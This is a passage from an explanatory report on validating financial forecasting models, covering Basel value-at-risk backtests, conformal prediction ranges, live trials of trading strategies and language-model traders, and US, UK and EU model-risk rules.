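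The model falls into one of three zones depending on the number of breaches. Four or fewer is green and has no consequence. Five to nine is yellow, where the supervisor asks for an explanation and will generally raise the multiplier that turns value at risk into required capital. In the 1996 rules, the multiplier started at 3 and rose by 0.4 for five breaches and by larger amounts for higher counts. Ten or more is red, which the committee treats as almost certain evidence of a faulty model.

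If breaches are independent from day to day, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a model lands in each zone:

| True share of days with a breach | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test flags a correct model in about one year out of nine, so over five separate years a correct model has a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. A model with twice as many breaches as it should have still has a 44% chance of a green result. If losses are normally distributed, a limit that they exceed on 3% of days needs to be nearly a quarter higher to be correct, but the model that set it still has a 13% chance of a green result.

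With only 250 days of data and so few breaches, any single pass mark would risk rejecting accurate models, passing inaccurate ones, or both, so the committee chose three zones instead. Testing at the 95% level would give more breaches to count, but the committee wanted the test to match the 99% level it used to set capital.

The test also doesn't account for when breaches happen or how large they are. Suppose losses exceed a limit on about 1% of days over five years, but all 12 breaches come in the last year. The test would rate the model green in each of the first four years and red only after the bank had taken the losses. The test is still in use, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also covers backtests of individual trading desks.

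### The breaches of March 2020

The start of the pandemic produced this pattern. The S&P 500 fell by more than 3% on five of the roughly 500 trading days in 2018 and 2019, so a fixed limit of 3% would have been about right as a 99% value at risk for the index. Between February 24 and March 27, 2020, the index fell by more than 3% on 11 days, including a fall of 12% on March 16. A model with that limit would have gone from the green zone to the red zone in five weeks. Banks' portfolios differ from the index, and many of their models raise the limit as volatility rises, but many banks still recorded a cluster of breaches that March.

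Under the rules, those breaches would have raised the capital that banks had to hold against their trading positions just as the banks were losing money. A bank can meet a higher requirement by selling assets, which pushes prices down further, as forced selling did in August 2007.

Supervisors therefore softened the penalty. In March, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the extra requirement by holding less capital against risks that their value-at-risk models did not cover. In April, the European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets by judgement, to make up for the part that rises with breaches. An EU law passed in June let supervisors ignore breaches from 2020 and 2021 that were not caused by flaws in the model.

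That condition is hard to apply. A limit based on quiet years will fail in any crisis, so a cluster of breaches may reflect a deficient model even when a bank can argue that no model could have foreseen a pandemic. Relief made sense as a way to avoid forced selling, whether or not the models were sound.

### Conformal prediction

Most value-at-risk models assume something about the shape of returns or about how volatility changes. Conformal prediction instead builds a range from the forecaster's own past errors, and it works with any forecaster. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the simplest version:

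1. Divide the historical data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Fit the forecaster on the training part.
3. Use it to forecast each outcome in the calibration part, and sort the n errors by size, ignoring their sign.
4. For a range that should contain 90% of outcomes, take the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. The range is the new forecast plus or minus that error.

Suppose a model of home prices has 99 calibration errors and the 90th smallest is $25,000. The 90% range for the next home is the forecast plus or minus $25,000. If the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no more than $25,000. The 90% chance holds for a bad forecaster too, but its ranges will be wide.

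A 99% range needs more data, because with 250 days of errors its limit depends entirely on the second-largest error of the year.

The guarantee for conformal ranges relies on exchangeability, meaning the data would be just as probable in any other order. Separate homes sold in the same month may come close to this, but daily returns do not, because volatile days cluster. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) uses conformal ranges for share volatility and notes that the usual guarantee doesn't hold because adjacent errors are related. It evaluates the ranges with simulations and real data instead. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites other work that found severe drops in coverage, the share of outcomes inside the range, when data change over time.

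Selection also breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, 5% of all offers exceed the home's value by more than 8.2%, so a company could use 8.2% as its 95% limit on overpayment. But sellers accept every offer above that limit and only half of offers overall, so the company overpays by more than 8.2% on 10% of the homes it buys.

The 90% guarantee also applies to both sides of the range together, so all the misses could be losses. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that earlier work used the lower end of a two-sided range as a value-at-risk limit, although nothing guarantees how often outcomes will fall below that end. The study's own method calibrates each side separately.

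### Ranges that adapt to a changing market

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that change over time. It adjusts the target after every outcome:

next target = current target + γ × (desired miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the target adjusts. With a desired miss rate of 1% and γ = 0.005, one miss lowers the target from 1% to about 0.5%, which widens the next range. It then takes 99 days without a miss to return to 1%. Three misses in a row push the target below zero, which makes the range infinite. A trader with an infinite loss limit cannot hold any position, so practical systems need a cap.

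Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data behave, but this can take a very long time when misses are meant to be rare. With these settings, the proof guarantees a miss rate within half a percentage point of 1% only after about 40,000 trading days, or 158 years. The actual miss rate is usually much closer to the target than this worst case, but that is something to test on data.

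Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, ran such a test on an index of the whole American stock market. The test covered 1,751 trading days from January 2018 to December 2024, with settings chosen on data from earlier years. Schmitt corrected three forecasters of the 99% value at risk. The first uses the worst days of the last 500, the second is a GARCH model, which updates its volatility estimate after each day's return, and the third uses boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method. The table shows the share of days with a breach and the average limit as a percentage of the portfolio. The time-weighted method is an ordinary conformal correction that gives recent errors more weight.

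| Forecaster | Breaches, uncorrected | Limit | Breaches, adaptive | Limit | Breaches, time-weighted | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 500 days | 1.83% | 3.41% | 1.48% | 4.57% | 0.86% | 4.93% |
| GARCH | 1.94% | 2.60% | 1.14% | 3.30% | 0.86% | 3.25% |
| Boosted trees | 4.05% | 1.98% | 1.14% | 3.79% | 0.91% | 3.75% |

The machine-learning forecaster was by far the most overconfident. It had the tightest limits, with breaches on 71 days instead of the expected 18 or so. That is about ten a year, enough to put it in the red zone of the Basel test. Both corrections brought its breach rate close to 1% but nearly doubled its average limit. A fund that keeps its value at risk at 2% of capital would invest about 101% of its capital under the uncorrected limit and 53% under the adaptive one.

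The test is too short to rank the corrections. A correct model's breach rate over 1,751 days has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, and every corrected figure in the table is within about two standard errors of 1%.

The corrections were less successful in volatile markets. When Schmitt sorted the test days into fifths by recent volatility, losses with the 500-day forecaster and the adaptive method exceeded the limit on 0.57% of days in the second and third calmest fifths and on 2.29% in the most volatile one. A separate statistical test checks whether these breaches can be predicted from earlier information, as they can when they cluster. Only 5 of the 18 corrected combinations passed it at the 99% level, and only one at the 97.5% level. Schmitt's own method, which gives more weight to past days with similar volatility, helped forecasters that are slow to adapt, but it also raised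 the 500-day forecaster's average limit to 5.21%.

Adaptive methods widen the range only after the misses have started. Schmitt notes that they guarantee the right breach rate only on average over all days, and that no method can guarantee it in every market condition without assumptions about the data. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) lists recent attempts at a better compromise, including one on large sets of crypto-assets.

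A range with perfect coverage does not protect a trader from an inflated forecast of the average return. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* points out that a standard conformal range does not separate market noise from uncertainty in the model itself, and in daily returns the noise is far larger. Suppose an asset returns 0.04% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, and a forecaster predicts 0.08%. A range of 1.645 percentage points on either side of the forecast would cover 89.97% of days, compared with 90.00% if the forecast were right. No practical test of coverage could detect that difference, but a trader who sized bets by the Kelly formula would bet twice as much as they should, and their capital would not grow in the long run.

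## What can a live trial show, and how long must it run?

A live trial tests a forecaster on days that have not happened yet, so hindsight cannot improve the result. Within weeks it can show whether orders fill at the expected prices and whether the software works as its designers intended. Detecting skill takes much longer. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about six years of live returns before a standard test can reliably tell it from a worthless one.

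### From logged forecasts to full size

A cautious firm commits money to a new forecaster in steps.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Logging: the model makes forecasts and nobody trades on them | Late or missing data, look-ahead bias in the backtest | All trading costs |
| Simulated trading at live prices | Slow decisions, impossible orders, bookkeeping errors | The effect of the orders on prices |
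| Small capital | Real fees, fill prices and broker failures | The cost of trading at full size |
| Growth under set limits | Market impact at each size | Rare crises, a slowly fading edge |

Logging forecasts lets the firm check directly for look-ahead bias. After a few months, it runs its backtest code over the same days, using its database as it stands by then. If the code's forecasts differ from the logged ones, the database probably contains figures that nobody had on the day, such as revised statistics.

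Simulated trading is only as realistic as its rules for filling orders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where language-model agents traded cryptocurrency contracts, mostly with pretend money. The simulator filled orders with no slippage, which is the gap between the price a trader expects and the price paid. It also left out the regular payments that holders of such contracts make to each other, and it closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

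Market impact appears only with real orders, and small orders understate it. A common rule of thumb estimates impact as a stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. For a stock that moves 2% a day, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume moves the price by about 2 basis points, and an order for 1% moves it by about 20. A strategy that earns 15 basis points per trade before impact would therefore make money in a trial with the smaller orders and lose money with the larger ones. To limit this risk, a firm can double its capital in steps and pause whenever measured costs exceed the forecast. It learns about costs quickly because it can measure them on every order. If costs vary by 30 basis points from order to order, 400 orders give the average with a standard error of 1.5 basis points.

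Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tried the same trading methods in a backtest, simulated trading and real trading. They tuned 32 methods on data up to 2024 and tested them on 2025 data. Then they ran 14 methods, chosen from the best in each family, in simulated trading from June 4 to September 21, 2026, and later repeated the backtest for those dates. The table shows median returns for the 14, calculated from their results.

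| | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Simulated trading, same dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-learning methods | +36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
| Six other methods, mostly language models | −29.9% | +9.4% | +13.2% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | +30.4% | +30.4% |

The two groups swapped places, and the backtest for the new dates shows the same swap, so the cause is the change of dates rather than the step from backtest to simulated orders. Part of the machine-learning methods' fall is also a selection effect, since they reached the second stage because of their 2025 results.

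Four methods then traded real money for 29 days. They returned between −14.7% and +3.7%, while Bitcoin gained 11.6%. The average gap between intended and actual prices was nearly six times as large as in simulated trading. The most profitable method, based on Alibaba's language model Qwen, made 3.7% with real money and 10.1% in simulation over the same days. Simulated trading predicted live returns slightly better than a backtest of those days, with an average error of 2.9 percentage points compared with 3.2. Four methods over four weeks are too few to tell whether that advantage is real.

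### How long until skill shows

With a standard error of about 1/√T, a worthless strategy has a 5% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1.645/√T over T years, so that is the pass mark for a test at the 5% level. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of S to clear that mark 80% of the time, S has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

S = (1.645 + 0.84) ÷ √T, so T ≈ 6.2 ÷ S²

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Live record needed |
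|---|---|
| 0.31 (the bank strategies' live median) | 64 years |
| 0.5 | 25 years |
| 1 | 6.2 years |
| 2 | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 months |
| 5 | 3 months |

The precision of an average return depends on the length of the record, so recording returns every hour instead of every month does not shorten the trial. Making more independent bets does, because it raises the Sharpe ratio. A quarter can be long enough to establish that a strategy making thousands of small trades a day works, but a manager's whole career may be too short for one that buys cheap shares and holds them for a year.

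This makes yearly reviews a poor way to judge slow strategies. After one year, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 26% chance of passing the test and a 16% chance of having lost money, while a worthless one has a 50% chance of having made money. A firm that drops every strategy after its first losing year will remove 97% of the worthless ones within five years, but also 58% of those with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

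Many published tests are too short by this standard. Zhang (2026, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. The median test covered 12 months, only long enough to detect a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 or higher, and a quarter of the tests covered six months or less. About half of the 75 papers deducted no trading costs.

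A live trial gives more evidence if it scores every forecast, including those that led to no trade. If a model ranks 500 shares each month and the rule trades only 20, the other 480 outcomes also help measure the model's skill. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 between forecasts and outcomes takes about 2,500 independent pairs, or five months of these forecasts. Shares move together, so the pairs aren't independent and the trial must run longer. Good forecasts also don't guarantee good trades, as the M6 competition showed.

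A lender running a live trial must wait to see which loans default, even if it has enough loans for a precise estimate. With 2,000 loans and a forecast default rate of 3.6%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so a doubling of defaults would be clear by the end of the year. However, the lender would continue making loans during that year, before it knew whether the forecasts were accurate.

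### Monitoring with rules set in advance

Because proof of skill comes so late, a firm needs a way to notice failure while a model is in use. Bank supervisors expect this too. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. At approval, record the average error or return that the model should produce and how much it normally varies. Take both from walk-forward tests, with the return already discounted for selection.
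2. After each period, measure how far the result fell short of the expected one, in standard deviations.
3. Add up the shortfalls with a cumulative-sum test, which lets small ones accumulate.
4. Act as agreed beforehand when the sum crosses a set level, for example by halving the positions and starting a review.

The running sum, C, starts at zero and changes each month:

new C = the larger of 0 and [old C + (expected return − actual return) ÷ σ − k]

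σ is the monthly standard deviation, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, usually half the drop worth detecting, in units of σ. A strategy with an expected return of 1% a month and a σ of 3.46% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. To detect a fall in its expected return to zero, k is 0.14. A month at −2% adds 0.87 − 0.14, or about 0.7, to C. If the next month returns +4%, it subtracts 1.0 and returns C to zero.

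The alarm level sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. These averages assume independent, normally distributed returns:

| Alarm level for C | Time between false alarms | Time to notice that the edge has gone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4 years | 1.4 years |
| 5.8 | 9 years | 2.3 years |
| 7.5 | 17 years | 3.2 years |
| 9.2 | 32 years | 4.1 years |

A firm that runs 20 such strategies at the 5.8 level will get a false alarm about every five months. The same alarm catches severe failures sooner, after about seven months if the average return drops by a full standard deviation a month.

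Many funds use a simpler rule and stop a strategy once it falls a set percentage below its peak. For the strategy above, whose volatility is 12% a year, a 12% limit would trigger after about two years on average even with the edge intact, and after one year without it. With a 24% limit, the averages are 25 years with the edge and four years without it.

Firms should also watch for forecast errors that make results better than expected. Zillow's unexpectedly high profit in the second quarter of 2021 was already a sign that its price forecasts were off. A second running sum for results above expectations would catch such errors.

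The rules for judging a live trial need to be set before the results come in, because repeated checks of the same record will eventually produce a seemingly significant result by chance. If someone checks a worthless strategy after each of its first 20 months, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, there is about a 25% chance that at least one check will look significant. Barton and colleagues saw one of their p-values go from 0.0067 to 0.19 and back to 0.0277 as data came in. They now commit to an analysis before seeing the data or report every version they tried.

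### Live tests of language-model traders

Since 2025, several groups have let language models trade in real time, so the models cannot have memorized the outcomes. DeepFund, described in *Time Travel is Cheating* (2025), ran nine models on American shares with simulated money and no fees. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on 15 American shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran six models on American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which combined four agent designs with five models on two shares and two cryptocurrencies.

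Alpha Arena gave each of six models $10,000 in real money to trade, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Qwen gained 22.3%. GPT-5 lost 59%, ending with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

The last column below uses the waiting-time formula to give the lowest true Sharpe ratio that each test was long enough to distinguish from zero.

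| Live test | Length | Result | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFund | 24 trading days, spring 2025 | 1 of 9 models made money; the S&P 500 fell 6.9% | 8.1 |
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 50 trading days, August–October 2025 | All 21 models made money | 5.6 |
| Agent Market Arena | 2 months, August–September 2025 | 23 of 80 combinations beat buying and holding | 6.1 (shares) |
| AI-Trader, American shares | 28 trading days, October–November 2025 | 3 of 6 models beat an index fund | 7.5 |
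| Alpha Arena | 17 days, October–November 2025 | 2 of 6 models made money | 11.5 |
| Yu and Zhou's real-money stage | 29 days, August–September 2026 | None of 4 methods beat Bitcoin | 8.8 |

Qian and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that their agents consistently outperform buying and holding. Their best result was a 40.8% return on Tesla with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, but buying and holding Tesla returned 46.9% with a ratio of 6.00. None of the 20 combinations of design and model matched that return. Across the four assets, 23 results beat buying and holding, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the only asset that fell. One design produced identical returns with all five models, so its five entries are effectively one result.

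The profits in LiveTradeBench are also hard to credit to skill. Every model made between 1.8% and 6.3% on shares, but the share prices of large American companies were rising at the time, and the main results include no buy-and-hold return for comparison. On Polymarket only four models gained, and the median lost 22%. LiveTradeBench also tested replacing each day's share positions with those from two days earlier, and returns hardly changed, so the daily decisions added little. The best and worst models on shares differed by 4.5 points. Wang found an average difference of 5.2 points between two runs of the same model over longer periods, so luck could account for the whole ranking.

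DeepFund's one profitable model, xAI's Grok 3 mini, gained 1.1%. It started with about 60% of its money in cash, which protected it when the market fell in April 2025. In AI-Trader, the best model made 9.6% on American shares while the index fund made 1.9%. At that model's volatility, a 28-day return has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so one lucky month could produce a lead that large. None of the six models beat the Chinese share index, and one beat the cryptocurrency index.

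Rankings also change from test to test. Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena, but over much the same weeks it came fifth of six on American shares in AI-Trader. DeepSeek's models made money in both tests but lost money in a six-week currency test that Jiang, Li and colleagues describe in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that model rankings in another benchmark, NextFund, changed from quarter to quarter.

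Running more agents does not make up for a trial of only a few weeks. From February 26 to March 18, 2026, Barton and colleagues ran 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real cryptocurrency, and 16.2% of the active accounts finished with a profit. All the accounts used one model and traded the same 12 tokens, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues advise counting market days instead of trades, because confidence intervals based on individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow.

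Tests lasting weeks are much better at showing how agents behave than whether they have skill, since every decision is an observation. On the platform with mostly simulated money, the median borrowing was five times the stake in calm and volatile markets alike, across 6,400 positions. One combination of settings was used in about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of forced closures. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 models trading Chinese shares in real time and checked whether each trade was reported faithfully, supported by evidence and consistent with the account. Of 1,070 trades, 73% failed at least one check. A firm can act on faults like these before it knows whether the agent has any skill.

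### The case for historical tests

Live results have weaknesses that historical tests avoid. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) objects that a live result covers a single stretch of time and cannot be repeated, which is a serious problem for models whose decisions vary from run to run. A historical test can run every model on the same days as many times as needed. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) replays ten periods of about 43 trading days, chosen to cover different market conditions, and one period of 548 days. But only one of the ten short periods falls after the main model's training cutoff, so the other nine depend on masking.

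Replays also make comparisons cheaper and more precise, because every model faces the same situations. Barton and colleagues gave three strong models 416 recorded situations from their platform and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, though the most expensive model cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. The comparison covered decisions over hours and did not measure profit.

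Crises are another reason to keep testing on historical data. If a severe crisis comes every ten years on average, a six-week trial has about a 1% chance of including one. A backtest can include 2008 and March 2020, although the next crisis may differ.

Live records are also subject to selection bias. A fund company can run ten small funds privately for a year, close the worst and advertise the best. If all ten have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best will still show a ratio of about 1.6 on average, even though every return in its record is real. Investors who see only the advertised fund need to correct for the number of funds tried, as they would for a backtest.

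An analyst can combine historical and live evidence by weighting each by its precision. Suppose a discounted backtest suggests a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5, and the first live year shows 1.5, with a standard error of 1. The live figure gets a quarter of the weight of the historical one, so the combined estimate is 0.7. If the first live year shows −0.5 instead, the combined estimate is 0.3.

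## What do regulators ask of firms that rely on such models?

Regulators rarely tell a firm how accurate a forecaster must be, or how long it must run live before the firm uses it with real money. The main exception is the Basel value-at-risk test, which ties a bank's capital requirement to the number of its forecasts that fail. Otherwise, regulators ask for evidence before a model is used, checks during use, limits on the harm a faulty model can do, and honesty when a firm shows a backtest to clients. Banks get the most detailed advice on testing forecasts, but since April 2026 American supervisors no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Trading firms face binding rules about the orders their algorithms send, but almost none about the forecasts behind those orders.

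| Rules | Who they cover | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (2011, replaced in 2026) | Banks | Evidence before use, checks during use |
| SS1/23 (UK, 2023) | Banks with approval to use their own capital models | Evidence before use, checks during use |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (EU) | Firms that trade by algorithm | Testing of trading systems, limits on harm |
| Market access rule (US, 2010) | Brokers with direct access to exchanges | Limits on harm |
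| Marketing rule (US, 2020) | Registered investment advisers | Honest presentation of backtests |

### Evidence before a bank uses a model

For fifteen years, American banks worked from the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies traced model risk to two sources, errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. A model that predicts mortgage defaults well can still cause losses if a bank applies it to credit cards.

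Before using a model, a bank was expected to document the model's purpose, justify the data and the main design choices, and test it under a variety of market conditions, including unusual ones. If reviewers found significant deficiencies, the bank was expected not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints.

The agencies asked firms to compare forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that played no part in the model's development, at intervals that match the forecast horizon. A forecast of defaults over one year therefore needs outcomes observed over one year. The agencies called this comparison back-testing and wrote that results on holdout samples "are not substitutes for back-testing". Investors use "backtest" to mean simulated trading, which is a different exercise.

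The definition of back-testing allows the comparison period to lie in the past, so a bank could keep 2019 data from its developers and use it for the back-test. If the model fails and the developers rework it and test it on 2019 again, that year has become part of the model's development, and a strict reviewer would ask for a new test period. But the agencies did not tell banks to count their attempts. The closest thing to a record of them was the inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, which would list a model the bank meant to use but not the hundred settings its developers might have rejected.

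On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve issued the replacement guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The guidance mentions both out-of-sample and out-of-time tests. An out-of-sample test may use cases from the same years as the training data, while an out-of-time test uses cases from a different period, normally a later one, as a historical split does.

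The agencies list random holdout tests and out-of-time tests among those a bank "may" run, so a bank can follow the guidance without testing its model on loans made after those it was trained on. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a year, and 2% of them default in each of 2016, 2017 and 2018, but 4% do in 2019. If the lender holds back a random fifth of all the loans for testing, the model forecasts a default rate of about 2.5%, and about 2.5% of the test loans default. If the lender instead trains on the first three years and tests on 2019, the model forecasts 2% and 4% default. Only the out-of-time test shows that the model would have underestimated defaults in 2019.

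Both versions of the guidance also ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can get the model changed. In 2011 the agencies said this requires incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk has the wrong incentives, and one whom the desk can overrule lacks influence. Independent review works well against errors that an outsider can see, such as accounts dated before their publication. It works less well against selection among many trials, because the reviewer usually sees only the finished model and its score. Without a record of the other trials, the reviewer cannot work out how good a best score to expect from luck alone.

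### Checks during use

Under the 2011 guidance, monitoring began when the model entered the bank's production systems, and the bank was to review every model at least once a year. It was to set limits on acceptable error and rebuild the model if outcomes kept falling outside them. The agencies named several checks:

- **Benchmarking.** The bank compares the model's output with that of another model or data source. The agencies warned that agreement can give false comfort.
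- **Overrides.** The bank records each time that staff ignore or alter the model's output, and whether they were right. If overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs revision.
- **Parallel runs.** When the bank adjusts a model, it tests both versions against actual outcomes before it switches.
- **Early warnings.** When outcomes take years to arrive, the bank watches faster indicators, such as missed payments in the first months of a loan. These add to the back-test and do not replace it.

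Zillow's shareholders alleged that managers raised the algorithm's offers. If they did, a record of these overrides would have shown whether losses came from the forecasts or from the managers' changes.

The agencies also warned against relying on a model's users to find its faults. Users seldom challenge results that favour them, and they may conclude that a model is safe because decisions based on it have made money. Zillow's managers did much the same in early 2021, when unexpectedly good resale prices led them to buy faster. The agencies added that validation is an important check in calm periods, when recent data contain little stress and estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

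To guard against overconfidence, the agencies also recommended a range of outputs instead of a single estimate where possible, and suggested adjusting results cautiously when the uncertainty was hard to measure. They asked banks to check whether value-at-risk breaches cluster, which the Basel count of breaches does not measure.

None of this specified how sensitive the monitoring had to be. A bank could meet the requirement by comparing a running sum of forecast errors with an alarm level set in advance, or by having someone write a yearly memo saying that the errors looked acceptable. These methods would differ greatly in how soon they detected a failing model.

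### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance keeps the main ideas of the 2011 guidance, including reviewing a model's concept, comparing its output with actual outcomes, monitoring it and having it challenged independently. It is much shorter and drops most of the specifics.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
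| Models | Quantitative methods with quantitative output | Complex quantitative methods, excluding generative and agentic AI |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Tests on held-back data | Not a substitute for back-testing | Development tests can count as outcomes analysis |
| Ranges in place of point forecasts | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Changes to model code | Only approved people can make them, and the bank logs them | Not mentioned |
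| Departure from the guidance | No statement about consequences | No supervisory criticism |

For a forecaster with only a historical record, the most important change in the table may be the one to outcomes analysis, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened. In 2011 the agencies kept this analysis separate from the tests that developers run on held-back data. In 2026 they list "testing conducted during model development" as one of its forms, alongside back-testing and ongoing monitoring reports. A bank can now reasonably argue that a good test on held-back historical data covers part of outcomes analysis. The guidance still describes monitoring after launch as sound practice and still says that validation generally comes before a model's first use. When an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validation, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more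 closely.

KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accounting firm's summary, notes that banks no longer face prescriptive requirements for tests of performance, sensitivity or stability, and that the rigor of testing should instead match how complex the model is, how much depends on it and what the bank uses it for. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, cites a 2025 statement that the earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

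The agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not complying with the guidance. The FDIC's announcement, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will bring none. A footnote to the joint text explains that supervisors can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. If a bank has never compared its model's predicted defaults with actual defaults, an examiner therefore cannot criticize the bank just because the guidance recommends the comparison. The examiner has to show that the omission is unsafe or breaks a law.

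### Language models and the gap in the guidance

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies call these models novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, so a bank that forecasts defaults with boosted decision trees can follow it, but a bank that uses a chatbot to rate the same borrowers has to rely on its own risk management practices. Systems that combine generative AI with other models are harder to classify. In Guo and Hauptmann's forecaster, for example, the small network that predicts returns is an ordinary statistical model, but its result depends on how a language model processes the news.

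The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information soon on banks' use of AI, covering generative and agentic models. The bankers' association welcomed the plan in the ABA Banking Journal (2026). By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine bank examinations without waiting for written rules, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

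On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the current administration's name for all AI. The framework mostly concerns generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the rest (OCC, 2026). Its sixteen components include a defined purpose, testing, performance monitoring, human control and independent challenge.

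The OCC suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure, the authority they hold and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits forecasters because the same language model poses little risk when its forecasts are only logged and much more when they set the size of a position.

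The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. An average would have hidden the one combination of settings behind most forced closures on Barton and colleagues' trading platform.

Banks do not have to follow the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, although it shows banks what examiners may ask. Much of it describes what a bank "may" do. It gives a bank that uses a language model to forecast returns a list of topics to prepare for, but it does not require a test for look-ahead bias, such as a test on dates after the training cutoff.

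### The British approach

In May 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its own statement, *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect a year later. It sets out five principles that the authority expects the firms it supervises to follow. They cover model identification and risk ranking, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The authority also asks each firm to make a senior manager accountable for model risk and to assess itself against the principles at least once a year.

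American supervisors set the scope mainly by firm size, whereas the British authority's statement applies to firms with approval to use internal models to calculate the capital they must hold against credit, market or counterparty risk. *PS6/23* (2023), the policy document behind the statement, records that the authority narrowed the scope to these firms after a consultation. A guest author on the website of the trade body UK Finance reports that Bank of England officials confirmed the principles also apply to these firms' other models.

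The British definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative output, so a language model that sorts borrowers into "strong" and "weak" can count as a model there. The same language model falls outside the April 2026 guidance in the United States. The consultancy Deloitte warns that monitoring becomes more important and more difficult as machine-learning models grow more complex.

A British bank that uses a new forecaster without independent validation has to explain why to its supervisor, whereas in the United States the supervisor has to show why the omission is unsafe.

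### Limits on what a trading algorithm can do

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, has applied in the European Union since January 2018. It covers trading firms whose computers decide features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. Unlike the bank guidance, it is binding law. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

1. Before launch or a substantial change, the firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. It also checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. A person whom senior management has named must approve the launch.
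2. The firm then deploys the algorithm within preset limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses.
3. During trading, automatic controls block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Staff monitor activity in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event.
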